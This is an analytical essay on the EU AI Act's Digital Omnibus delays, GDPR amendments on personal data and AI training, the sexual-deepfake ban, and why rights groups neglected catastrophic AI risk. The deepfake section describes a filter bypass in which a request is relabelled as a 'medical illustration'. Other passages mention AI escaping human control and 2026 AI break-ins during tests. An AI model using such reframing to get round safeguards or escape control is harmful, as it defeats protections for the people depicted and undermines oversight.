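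The Advisory Forum represents companies and civil society and advises on the Act as a whole. In November 2026 its members elected two co-chairs for the next two years, one of whom was Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe, who had campaigned against the third draft. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* names AI companions and AI agents as the subjects on which the AI Office may want the Forum's advice. The Forum can give opinions on enforcement but cannot issue formal alerts as the panel can.

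Some of the civil society groups see the two concerns as compatible. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which had signed the letter about rights in March 2025, called in November 2026 for full enforcement of the rules for frontier models. In a letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, they and their co-signatories objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. They had computing power and test results in mind, but officials would need the same capacity to check a provider's claim that a bias is not specific to its new model.

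## The Digital Omnibus and the appeal to competitiveness

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). The duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to begin the same day, but less than a week earlier a new law had postponed them to December 2027. That law was part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 package of amendments to the AI Act, the GDPR and other digital laws.

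The package has two main parts. Parliament and the Council adopted the part on the AI Act in the summer of 2026. They are still working on the part on data, which would amend the GDPR, and its content could change considerably.

### From the Draghi report to the omnibus

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States in productivity mainly because it had missed out on digital technology, and that its own rules were partly to blame. He said that limits on storing and processing data raised companies' costs and made it harder to assemble large datasets for training AI. He also criticised the AI Act's extra duties for general-purpose models trained with computing power above a set threshold.

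Draghi feared that without growth Europe would no longer be able to pay for its social model or defend its values. Rights organisations cannot easily dismiss this argument, because courts, benefits and data protection authorities all depend on tax revenue.

The European Commission applied the argument to data, which its proposal called "a fundamental resource in the EU economy" and sought to make easier to use for AI. According to a note by the Council of the EU (2026), the data part aims to "improve EU competitiveness while preserving existing policy goals and protections". *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the package's promised savings at €5 billion by 2029, about 0.03% of what the EU economy produces in a single year. The economic case therefore depends much less on saved paperwork than on whether simpler rules lead companies to build and use more AI in Europe, which is far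 harder to estimate.

In November 2025 a majority of national governments still refused to reopen the GDPR, though they would consider specific adjustments, according to Agence Europe's *General Data Protection Regulation European ministers discuss way forward for simplified application*. By March 2026 EU leaders were urging lawmakers to keep up the momentum of simplification, according to another note by the Council of the EU.

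### The new dates for high-risk systems

The AI part of the Digital Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring, benefits, policing and asylum | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
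| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) explains in its preamble that the rules were delayed because the technical standards for complying with them were late, as were the national authorities. Both problems were real. Without a standard, a company has to guess how accurate its system must be, and without an authority nobody can check. But the governments that voted for the delay were responsible for setting up those authorities, and the delay harms the people the rules should have protected.

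### What the delay means for one job applicant

Suppose a software company releases a recruitment tool in January 2027. Two months later, a private employer uses it to rank applicants. The tool puts one woman near the bottom because her CV has a three-year gap from when she was looking after her children, and she gets no interview.

Under the original timetable, the software company would have had to check its training data for bias before selling the tool. The employer would have had to tell her that it was using a high-risk system, and she could have asked what part the ranking played in the decision. In March 2027 neither company has these duties. The EU did not postpone the article on explanations, but that article covers only high-risk systems. The rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so she probably cannot rely on the article yet.

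Her position may not improve in December 2027 either. The Act exempts systems that are already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. The original cut-off was August 2026, so a tool released in January 2027 would have had to comply. Now that the cut-off is December 2027, the same tool is exempt, and the company may keep selling new copies of it. If the woman applies in 2029 to another employer that uses the tool, she may still lack these protections.

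The exemption could therefore last much longer than the sixteen-month delay. Its length depends on what counts as a significant change, since companies update software often. For systems intended for public authorities, it ends in August 2030 at the latest. A city that starts using a new benefits-scoring system in 2027 could run it for about three years before the high-risk rules apply.

The woman can still demand a copy of her data under the GDPR or sue for sex discrimination, but she would first have to suspect that software had ranked her unfairly.

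### What lawmakers simplified, and what they kept

Much of the simplification is for smaller companies, which can use a shorter form for technical documentation and a simpler quality management system. Lawmakers extended some of these concessions, including lower maximum fines, to companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. AI in machinery will fall mainly under the machinery regulation, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028. Employers must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

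The amended Act could help people who suffer discrimination by allowing more organisations to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Providers of high-risk systems could already do this. Organisations that use high-risk systems, and those that develop or use other AI, now can too. They must first establish that anonymous or artificial data would not be enough, and delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. It is difficult to find out whether software treats an ethnic minority worse without knowing who belongs to it, although some people may object on privacy grounds to more organisations holding such data.

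The Council resisted some of the Commission's plans. Stieffatre's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* reports that governments moved towards a stricter text than the Commission's, at the risk of undoing its attempt to simplify. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that they claim are exempt from the high-risk rules. CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules* reports that the Council insisted on registration. The final law keeps this requirement but reduces the details that providers must register.

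Some critics think the result simplifies too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, had already argued that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels has only given itself more time. Her criticism is fair about the high-risk duties, because most companies will face almost the same list in December 2027 as they would have faced in August 2026. The delay does not fix any duty that costs more than it is worth, and it leaves people without the protection of the worthwhile duties for longer.

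### The ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The Commission had not proposed either ban. The Council added them, and Parliament supported them.

A company breaks the rule if it sells a system intended for such material, like an app that "undresses" people in photographs. A company with a general image generator also breaks it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such images without significant technical changes and the company has no reasonable safeguards to prevent this.

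Suppose an image generator blocks requests to undress a woman in a photograph but produces the image whenever the user calls it a medical illustration. If the company learns of the trick and does nothing, it probably violates the ban. It may have a defence if its filters were good, the trick worked only once and the company fixed the fault promptly.

The ban covers only intimate parts and explicit sexual activity, so it does not apply to a fake picture of a real woman in a bikini, even if she finds it humiliating. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes private, non-professional use. A pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate would therefore have to answer under national criminal law, while the maker of the app could face a fine under the AI Act.

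Lawmakers added this prohibition to a package meant to reduce regulation. It was probably much easier to agree on than the ban on live face recognition that campaigners had wanted. The victims are easy to identify, and no police force or ministry wanted to keep using the technology.

### The proposed definition of personal data

The GDPR covers only personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. A narrower definition would therefore weaken every right in the regulation, from access to erasure, without changing the wording of those rights.

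The Commission wanted the GDPR to state that information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if another organisation can. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes, keeps the key that links each code to a name, and gives the records to an AI company. The records are pseudonymised, since the hospital can still reverse the coding. Under the proposal, they would be personal data for the hospital but perhaps not for the AI company, which could then train a model on them without any duties under the GDPR.

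The Commission could cite the Court of Justice, which had held in September 2025 that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. A research company that has no key for re-identifying patients, and no interest in their names, may reasonably ask why it should have the same duties as the hospital that supplied the data.

But removing names often hides people less well than it seems to. In a postcode area of 5,000 people with ages spread evenly up to 80, about 84% have a date of birth that nobody else there shares. If the records include dates of birth and postcodes, anyone with a list of residents' names and dates of birth could put names to most of them. Whether a patient had rights against the company would depend on what other data the company could obtain, which the patient would have no way of knowing.

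EDRi's *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) objects that the same dataset could be personal data for one organisation and not for another, which would make the law less uniform. In a joint opinion of February 2026, the EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and the EDPS, opposed the change. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

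Governments had opposed the new definition since February, and in its negotiating position of 21 October 2026 the Council kept the existing one. It added rules on pseudonymisation, with technical and legal guidance from the EDPB. Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that these rules are also meant to make AI training easier, so part of the Commission's plan may survive in another form. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv calls the Council's retreat from simplifying the GDPR a step in completely the wrong direction.

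### AI training as a legitimate interest

AI developers already cite legitimate interest as their legal basis for training on personal data, but regulators and courts have to weigh that interest against people's rights in each case. The Commission proposed a new GDPR article, 88c, that would expressly allow developers to rely on legitimate interest. The Council's version is numbered 88bis and covers developing and operating AI. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the provision would write a disputed practice into law.

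| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Depends on whom each organisation can identify | Unchanged, with new rules on pseudonymisation |
| AI training | Can rely on legitimate interest | Can rely on legitimate interest |
| Objecting to training | Unconditional right | Existing right under the GDPR |
| Cookies | Websites must respect a choice made once, for instance in the browser | No such duty; more cookies allowed without consent |

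Parliament does not yet have a position. It expects to adopt one in February 2027, and only then can the trilogue begin.

The Council reversed its position on AI training. In April 2026 governments explicitly opposed the new article, which Agence Europe reported under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Their position was stricter than the advice of the EDPB and the EDPS, which had accepted legitimate interest in principle if the law also contained safeguards. Ireland took over the Council presidency in July and had put the article back into the text by September.

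Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to Rudl. Yet noyb's *AI* (2026) lists Germany among the supporters of the AI article. The two accounts may be compatible, because the German objections Rudl reports mainly concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

### The arguments over the training clause

Digital rights groups oppose the data part, and Rudl mentions trade unions and consumer organisations among its other critics. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), by ETUCE, the European federation of education unions, asked governments to reject Article 88bis because it would let companies train AI on students' and teachers' data.

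Max Schrems, noyb's founder, says that everything people have ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use", in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026). The group calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation". It says the text would also cover people who have never been an AI company's customers, and chats or posts from decades ago. In its view, the Council's safeguards only repeat existing duties.

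That last criticism seems justified if, as noyb reports, the Council merely refers to the GDPR's general right to object. That right requires reasons connected with a person's own situation, whereas the Commission had proposed an unconditional one. But noyb probably goes too far in saying that AI processing would automatically be lawful. The article refers to the GDPR's existing clause on legitimate interest, so a court could still decide against the company over, say, a child's medical history. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* makes the more cautious objection that the article risks creating a presumption in favour of large-scale reuse. A regulator would then start by assuming that training is acceptable, and the person affected would in practice have to explain why it is not.

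Supporters can reply that uncertainty hurts small developers most, because a start-up may give up after one letter from a regulator, while Meta can afford years of litigation over its training data. White reports that Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister responsible for European affairs, said the Council's measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation".

noyb expects the opposite effect, because most European companies have neither as much data nor as much capital as their American competitors. Both predictions could be right for different kinds of data. Anyone can scrape the public web, so clearer rules there would help the start-up too. Only Google, Meta and a few others hold the messages, photographs and search histories of hundreds of millions of people, and the article would make it easier for them to use this material. Even some business lawyers are unconvinced.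 White cites Lokke Moerel of the law firm Morrison & Foerster, who thinks the Commission's original proposals on AI training create more problems than they solve.

The proportionality test would require lawmakers to show that the article is necessary. Competitiveness is a legitimate aim, but lawmakers would need evidence that European developers lack training data because of the GDPR. They would also need evidence that a milder rule, such as one limited to public text or one with an unconditional right to object, would not help developers enough. noyb complains that the Commission carried out no fundamental rights assessment. If the article becomes law, opponents can challenge it in a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice to test it against the Charter.

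### What the rights argument achieved

Rights organisations did best where data protection authorities and national governments shared their objections, as with the definition of personal data. They also had some success where they could point to a specific safeguard that would be lost, such as the registration of systems that providers consider exempt. They were less successful against the delay, because lawmakers could justify it by the missing standards without arguing against rights. On AI training, the rights argument seemed to have prevailed in April but had lost in the Council by October.

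Neither side said much about catastrophic risk. The AI part did not amend Articles 51 to 55, the core of the rules for models with systemic risk, even though Draghi had criticised their computing threshold. Lawmakers even strengthened the AI Office by making it the sole supervisor of most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. They probably left the articles alone because these apply to only a few companies, most of them American, so removing them would have saved European businesses very little. The rules on weapons and loss of control thus became enforceable on schedule, while those on hiring and welfare were delayed.

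noyb came closest to using catastrophic risk as an argument. It remarked that governments were making this gift to AI companies even though leading figures in those companies warn of "enormous risks" from their own products. It did not specify the risks or argue that restricting personal data would make models safer. That would have been hard to show, because large developers already train on vast amounts of scraped text, and Article 88bis would mainly make this practice safer for them legally.

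Supporters of the package do not appear to have discussed whether faster AI development might also bring its dangers sooner. Parliament and the Council voted on the AI part in June, too early to respond to the break-ins of summer 2026, since OpenAI confirmed its incident in July. The Council knew about the break-ins by October, but its position on the data part concerned what companies may feed into a model, not what the model might do afterwards, which was the question the break-ins raised.

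## Why rights organisations gave catastrophic risk little attention

The rights organisations that opposed the Digital Omnibus argued mainly about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to complain. They had set out similar priorities in 2021, before most people had heard of large language models. Their limited attention to catastrophic risk has several plausible explanations, which fit different periods.

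### How often the subject came up

The coalition's joint statement, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (November 2021), makes 30 recommendations, none of which mentions extinction, a loss of human control or weapons built with the help of AI. The coalition wanted lawmakers to be able to update the lists of banned and high-risk uses as technology develops. This would have helped with new dangers of any kind, but the coalition had "emerging risks for fundamental rights" in mind. Its main demands in the 2023 negotiations, such as those on impact assessments, policing and migration, did not concern catastrophic risk either.

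Five later texts do discuss existential risk: two by Access Now, two by AlgorithmWatch and one by Amnesty International staff. All five respond to other people's warnings. Only AlgorithmWatch's 2025 position paper supports a specific precaution. It approves of companies testing whether their models could help with weapons.

This sample of six documents is small, and it probably overstates the organisations' interest in catastrophic risk because it includes the texts best known for addressing the subject. Nobody appears to have made a fuller count. *AI Regulation in the European Union*, the first systematic analysis of what companies, campaign groups and others wanted from the AI Act, came out in May 2023, before most of these texts.

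Some public bodies that regularly deal with fundamental rights took a wider view of AI than campaign groups did. In a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, the European Parliament acknowledged that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. The Dutch data protection authority, which also coordinates the country's oversight of algorithms, has published regular reports since 2023 on AI risks that go well beyond personal data.

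### The search for a victim

Rights lawyers look for a victim and an interference, and a catastrophe that has not happened has neither. The European Court of Human Rights has been strict about this in cases on nuclear power. In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v Switzerland* (1997), people living near a nuclear power station wanted a court to review the decision to let it keep operating. The Court held that the Convention gave them no right to such a review because they had not shown that they personally faced a danger that was serious, specific and, "above all, imminent".

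The court rejected a similar complaint in *Athanassoglou* in 2000. According to the legal database Lexploria, it also said the applicants seemed to be contesting "the very principle of the use of nuclear energy", or at least trying to move the final decision from the government to the courts. Someone who complained that an AI laboratory might one day lose control of a model would face both objections.

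In *Risk Regulation and the European Convention on Human Rights*, Seminara (2017) quotes seven judges who dissented in 1997 and wanted to reinforce the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities should act against a serious danger before scientists have settled how likely it is. She also cites a French scholar who argues that the principle should not depend on whether a danger is imminent. In this scholar's view, the court often treats scientific disagreement as an obstacle to precaution, when it should be the reason for it.

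However, campaigners can lobby without a victim. The coalition wanted lawmakers to ban forecasts of where crime will happen and forecasts used to stop migration, although neither needs to identify anyone. Reclaim Your Face wanted to ban live face recognition even in cities that had never tried it. The legal method explains why catastrophic risk is hard to litigate, but not why it is missing from campaigners' demands to lawmakers.

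### The state's duty to protect life

Human rights law may also apply more broadly to catastrophic risk than the nuclear cases suggest. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the right to life obliges states to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction. All three are law professors in Hong Kong, and Druzin signed the 2023 extinction statement.

The ban on taking life gives Druzin and colleagues' argument limited support, because under international human rights law it binds only states, not companies. The UN's guiding principles on business are not legally binding. But states must also protect people from dangers the state did not create, including natural disasters, so Druzin and colleagues see no reason why this duty should exclude an AI system that nobody controls any more.

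The Strasbourg court has developed the duty in cases about dangerous activities, such as those over an explosion at a rubbish tip beside a slum in Turkey (*Öneryıldız*, 2004) and a release of water from a reservoir in Russia (*Kolyadenko*, 2012). A state must assess the risks of these activities and regulate their "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision". It must also make the people in charge take practical steps to protect those in danger, though it has some choice of means. For AI, the duty might require a government to find out which companies on its territory train highly capable models, set safety rules for them and give an authority the power to intervene.

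The main difficulty is uncertainty. When the police fail to protect a particular person, the court asks whether they knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to that person's life. Nobody could meet this test for extinction. Druzin and colleagues reply that the test is meant for threats to individuals, and that a looser one applies to grave dangers to society as a whole. They cite the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a worldwide treaty on civil and political rights. In 2019 the committee wrote that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and it endorsed a precautionary approach to climate change and environmental damage.

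These authorities only partly support the argument. The Committee's comment on precaution was about the environment, and its views do not bind the Strasbourg court. Druzin and colleagues also rely on *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Committee considered the danger from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead but found no violation of the right to life. The rubbish tip and the reservoir were familiar kinds of hazard, close to particular people's homes.

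The EU's own courts have been more generous, though mostly to governments that wanted to act. They have ruled that authorities may restrict a product before its dangers are fully clear. The EU could cite these rulings if it took a model off the market and the developer invoked its freedom to conduct a business. They would be less useful to a citizen trying to force a reluctant government to regulate.

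Opponents of such regulation reject precaution here. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar McGinnis, who contrasts the certain benefits of AI with a danger on which experts disagree. In reply, they cite Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle who still accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

Writing about nuclear tests, Seminara argues that someone who tests a technology to find out what harm it can do accepts that harm may follow. The state should therefore answer for omitted precautions that later prove to have been necessary. This is her opinion and not the court's case law, but it also fits AI laboratories, since the AI break-ins of 2026 happened during tests.

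### The climate ruling and its limits

The most promising precedent is a climate case, *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of older Swiss women and four of its members complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little to limit emissions. The court dismissed the four women's complaints but allowed the association to sue, and the association won.

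To count as a victim, an individual must face a particularly severe risk from climate change and have a pressing need for personal protection. The court called this threshold "especially high", and none of the women reached it. An association has to meet three other conditions:

- It exists lawfully in the country concerned or has the right to act there.
- Its statutes commit it to defending the human rights of its members or other affected people, which can include defending them against climate change.
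- It is genuinely qualified to represent people who face specific threats to their lives, health or well-being.

The association does not have to show that any of its members would count as a victim. The European Court of Human Rights justified this by calling climate change "a common concern of humankind" and pointing to people whose rights it may irreversibly damage in the future. It found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because the country had set no carbon budget or other national limit on its emissions. It did not find a violation of the right to life, which normally requires a real and imminent risk.

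Suppose a French association with 5,000 members sues France because a company there tests highly capable AI models and no authority supervises the tests. Its members could hardly claim to be victims, since they face the same danger as everyone else. The association could easily meet the first two conditions but would find the third harder, because it would have to show a specific threat to the people it represents.

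On climate change, the court had the findings of the UN's climate panel and studies attributing tens of thousands of premature deaths in Europe since 2000 to heatwaves. The Swiss government offered nothing that cast doubt on this evidence. AI has caused no comparable deaths, and experts disagree about whether it could cause extinction. States have also agreed on climate targets that a judge can use to measure a government's efforts, but they have set none for AI.

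The court limited its reasoning on associations to climate change. *Victim or not*, an analysis by the environmental law charity ClientEarth, contrasts *KlimaSeniorinnen* with the later case of *Cannavacciuolo* (January 2025), which concerned decades of illegal waste dumping in an area of Italy with 2.9 million inhabitants. In that case the court accepted complaints from individuals but dismissed those of the associations. An association worried about AI could therefore not count on the rule for climate cases.

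France could also reply that the Commission supervises general-purpose models, and nobody can sue the EU in Strasbourg unless the EU joins the European Convention on Human Rights. Most of the leading developers are American, and the United States is not a party to the Convention either.

The analogy therefore works best for the modest claim that a government has never studied the danger or put anyone in charge of it. A judge could decide this without estimating the probability of extinction, much as the court faulted Switzerland for not quantifying its emission limits. Persuading a court that a government's existing rules are too lenient would be much harder.

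The climate case also weakens the idea that rights lawyers ignored catastrophic risk because of their method. The International Commission of Jurists, whose Dutch section had sued over SyRI, intervened in KlimaSeniorinnen, as did several other human rights bodies. These lawyers regarded climate change as a human rights problem and looked for a way to bring it before a court, even though the danger was diffuse and largely in the future.

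### Mandate, experience and money

Digital rights groups have interpreted their mandate broadly, which makes it less likely that they gave catastrophic risk little attention simply because they considered it someone else's job. *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* has nine headings, one of which covers the energy that AI systems use and the greenhouse gases they cause. Rights organisations have also worked on weapons, including technology that is still under development. Human Rights Watch has campaigned for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and in 2020 it published a survey of countries' positions on the subject.

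A lack of expertise probably mattered more. Testing whether a model gives useful help with a nerve agent requires chemists and secure facilities, while interviewing a claimant who has lost a benefit requires neither. But the coalition could have found partners who knew more about such tests, as it had for other subjects.

Ten organisations drafted the 2021 statement. Besides digital rights groups, they included Fair Trials, which works on criminal justice; PICUM, a network concerned with undocumented migrants; the European Disability Forum; and ANEC, which represents consumers when technical standards are drawn up. The statement covers predictive policing, migration, accessibility and technical standards, which closely match its drafters' fields. Its focus also fits the events of that year. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January, and Amnesty published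 its report on the affair in October.

The best explanation for rights organisations' silence on catastrophic risk in 2021 is that people who had spent years on welfare and policing cases wrote about what they had learned from those cases. This explanation is less convincing after March 2023, when the extinction warnings were widely reported and the organisations chose to oppose them.

There is little evidence for the popular explanation that rights organisations gave catastrophic risk little attention because of their funding. A foundation that supports work on discrimination may well steer a small organisation towards that subject. Showing this would require evidence of grant conditions, or of a change of subject after a new grant, and nobody appears to have published either. Amnesty gets most of its money from individual supporters, yet it gave catastrophic risk no more attention than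 the organisations that depend on foundations.

Some funders focused on catastrophic risk also support work on problems that concern rights organisations. The Future of Life Institute (2024) says that it makes grants to academics who work on reducing the concentration of power in the AI industry, which is also a concern of AlgorithmWatch.

### Distrust and considered judgement

After 2023, distrust of AI companies became a much more important reason. Kayser-Bril points out that even the nuclear industry has always played down the risk of a catastrophe, and he finds it suspicious that AI executives do the opposite. An organisation that has spent years exposing companies' misleading claims would naturally suspect that such warnings are a sales pitch.

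Distrust cannot explain the earlier silence, though, because the 2021 statement came 16 months before the pause letter. Distrust also need not lead to neglect. Someone who distrusts a company has good reason to want outsiders to inspect its most dangerous products. Rights organisations apply this reasoning to police software, and they could have applied it to models that might help to build a weapon.

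The most respectable explanation is that the organisations considered the risk and judged it small or badly posed. This is true of AlgorithmWatch, which argued at length in a 2025 paper that calculations about extinction rest on invented probabilities and push questions of justice aside. That paper, however, appeared two and a half years after the pause letter. Access Now said much sooner that the danger would never materialise, but it did not explain why.

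The organisations' early neglect of catastrophic risk was therefore probably not deliberate. They were busy with other cases and other partners, and in 2021 hardly anyone in Brussels was asking them about extinction. The warnings came while the AI Act could still be amended, and partly from companies the organisations distrusted. Most of the organisations defended their existing priorities, but only AlgorithmWatch developed this defence into a full argument.

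### Catastrophic risk in EU policy

Catastrophic risk soon entered the law even though campaign groups had neglected it. A recital of the AI Act mentions the risk of an AI system escaping human control, and the Code of Practice makes it one of the four risks that providers must always assess. Druzin and colleagues write that the Act does not address this risk, but they overlook its rules for general-purpose models.

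Since then, the subject has moved to the centre of EU policy. In September 2026 von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the EU has backed a plan by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Some observers now worry that catastrophic risk gets too much attention, and MLex ran a news analysis headlined *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* But resources are still modest. When the Commission gained its powers over these models, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan.

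Catastrophic risk was marginal in EU policy mainly between 2020 and 2022. The Commission's 2021 proposal left out general-purpose models because it sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. The rights organisations had not chosen this method and called it dysfunctional.

If Europeans had never treated AI as a fundamental-rights issue, the Act would probably have had fewer bans and no fundamental rights impact assessment. It is much less clear that it would have had stricter rules against catastrophe, because the strongest resistance to binding rules for general-purpose models came from France, Germany and Italy in November 2023, which were concerned about their own AI companies.

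Groups worried about extinction helped to overcome that resistance. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* lists the defeat of the exemption among the group's achievements. This gives one group a lot of credit, since Parliament had voted for rules for foundation models months before the campaign began. ControlAI also objected that the exemption would burden small companies, as critics of the pause letter had that spring.

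The rights view may even have helped. When ChatGPT appeared, the EU Parliament already had before it a draft law on AI meant to protect both safety and fundamental rights. Legislators could add a chapter to that draft instead of having to start from nothing in 2023.

Campaigners, officials and members of Parliament had limited time, and they spent much of it on face recognition and the high-risk list. With more pressure from civil society, the rules for general-purpose models might have come earlier or included independent checks before release. But governments would have had to agree, and in late 2023 three of the largest wanted lighter rules.

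The negotiators did not treat fundamental rights and catastrophic risk as competing concerns. In their March 2025 letter about the Code of Practice, Benifei, Artigas and their colleagues (2025) asked the Commission to protect society against systemic risks to "health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy".

### Joint action by rights and safety groups

Rights and safety groups have worked together several times, mostly on how the AI Act should work and rarely on catastrophic risk. In two cases, safety groups supported rights groups' demands. The Future of Life Institute signed the 2021 statement, although none of its 30 recommendations mentions catastrophic risk, the institute's main concern. In March 2025, The Future Society and Pour Demain, both safety groups, joined CDT Europe and ARTICLE 19 in asking for compulsory assessments of risks to rights.

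Support from rights groups for safety campaigns is harder to find. Safety organisations initiated a 2025 appeal for international "red lines" on AI, which has a few supporters from the rights community. *Individual Signatories* lists Gry Hasselbalch, co-founder of DataEthics, a group that had signed the 2021 statement. She signed as an individual, so her signature does not commit the group.

The call for full enforcement of the rules for frontier models in November 2026 came from The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French safety centre CeSIA. According to Uuk, who writes his newsletter for the Future of Life Institute, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. He names no rights organisation among the signatories. The letter asks the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.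 It also supports Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

Rights organisations had made similar requests in their own letters. In July 2025, EDRi and others wrote a letter against delaying the AI Act. Two months later, in EDRi's *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025), 31 organisations complained that governments were missing the deadline for appointing national authorities. Amnesty International's *Joint statement* called on the Commission to stop any attempt to reopen the Act. The Act included the rules on weapons and loss of control, but these were not the reason the organisations defended it.
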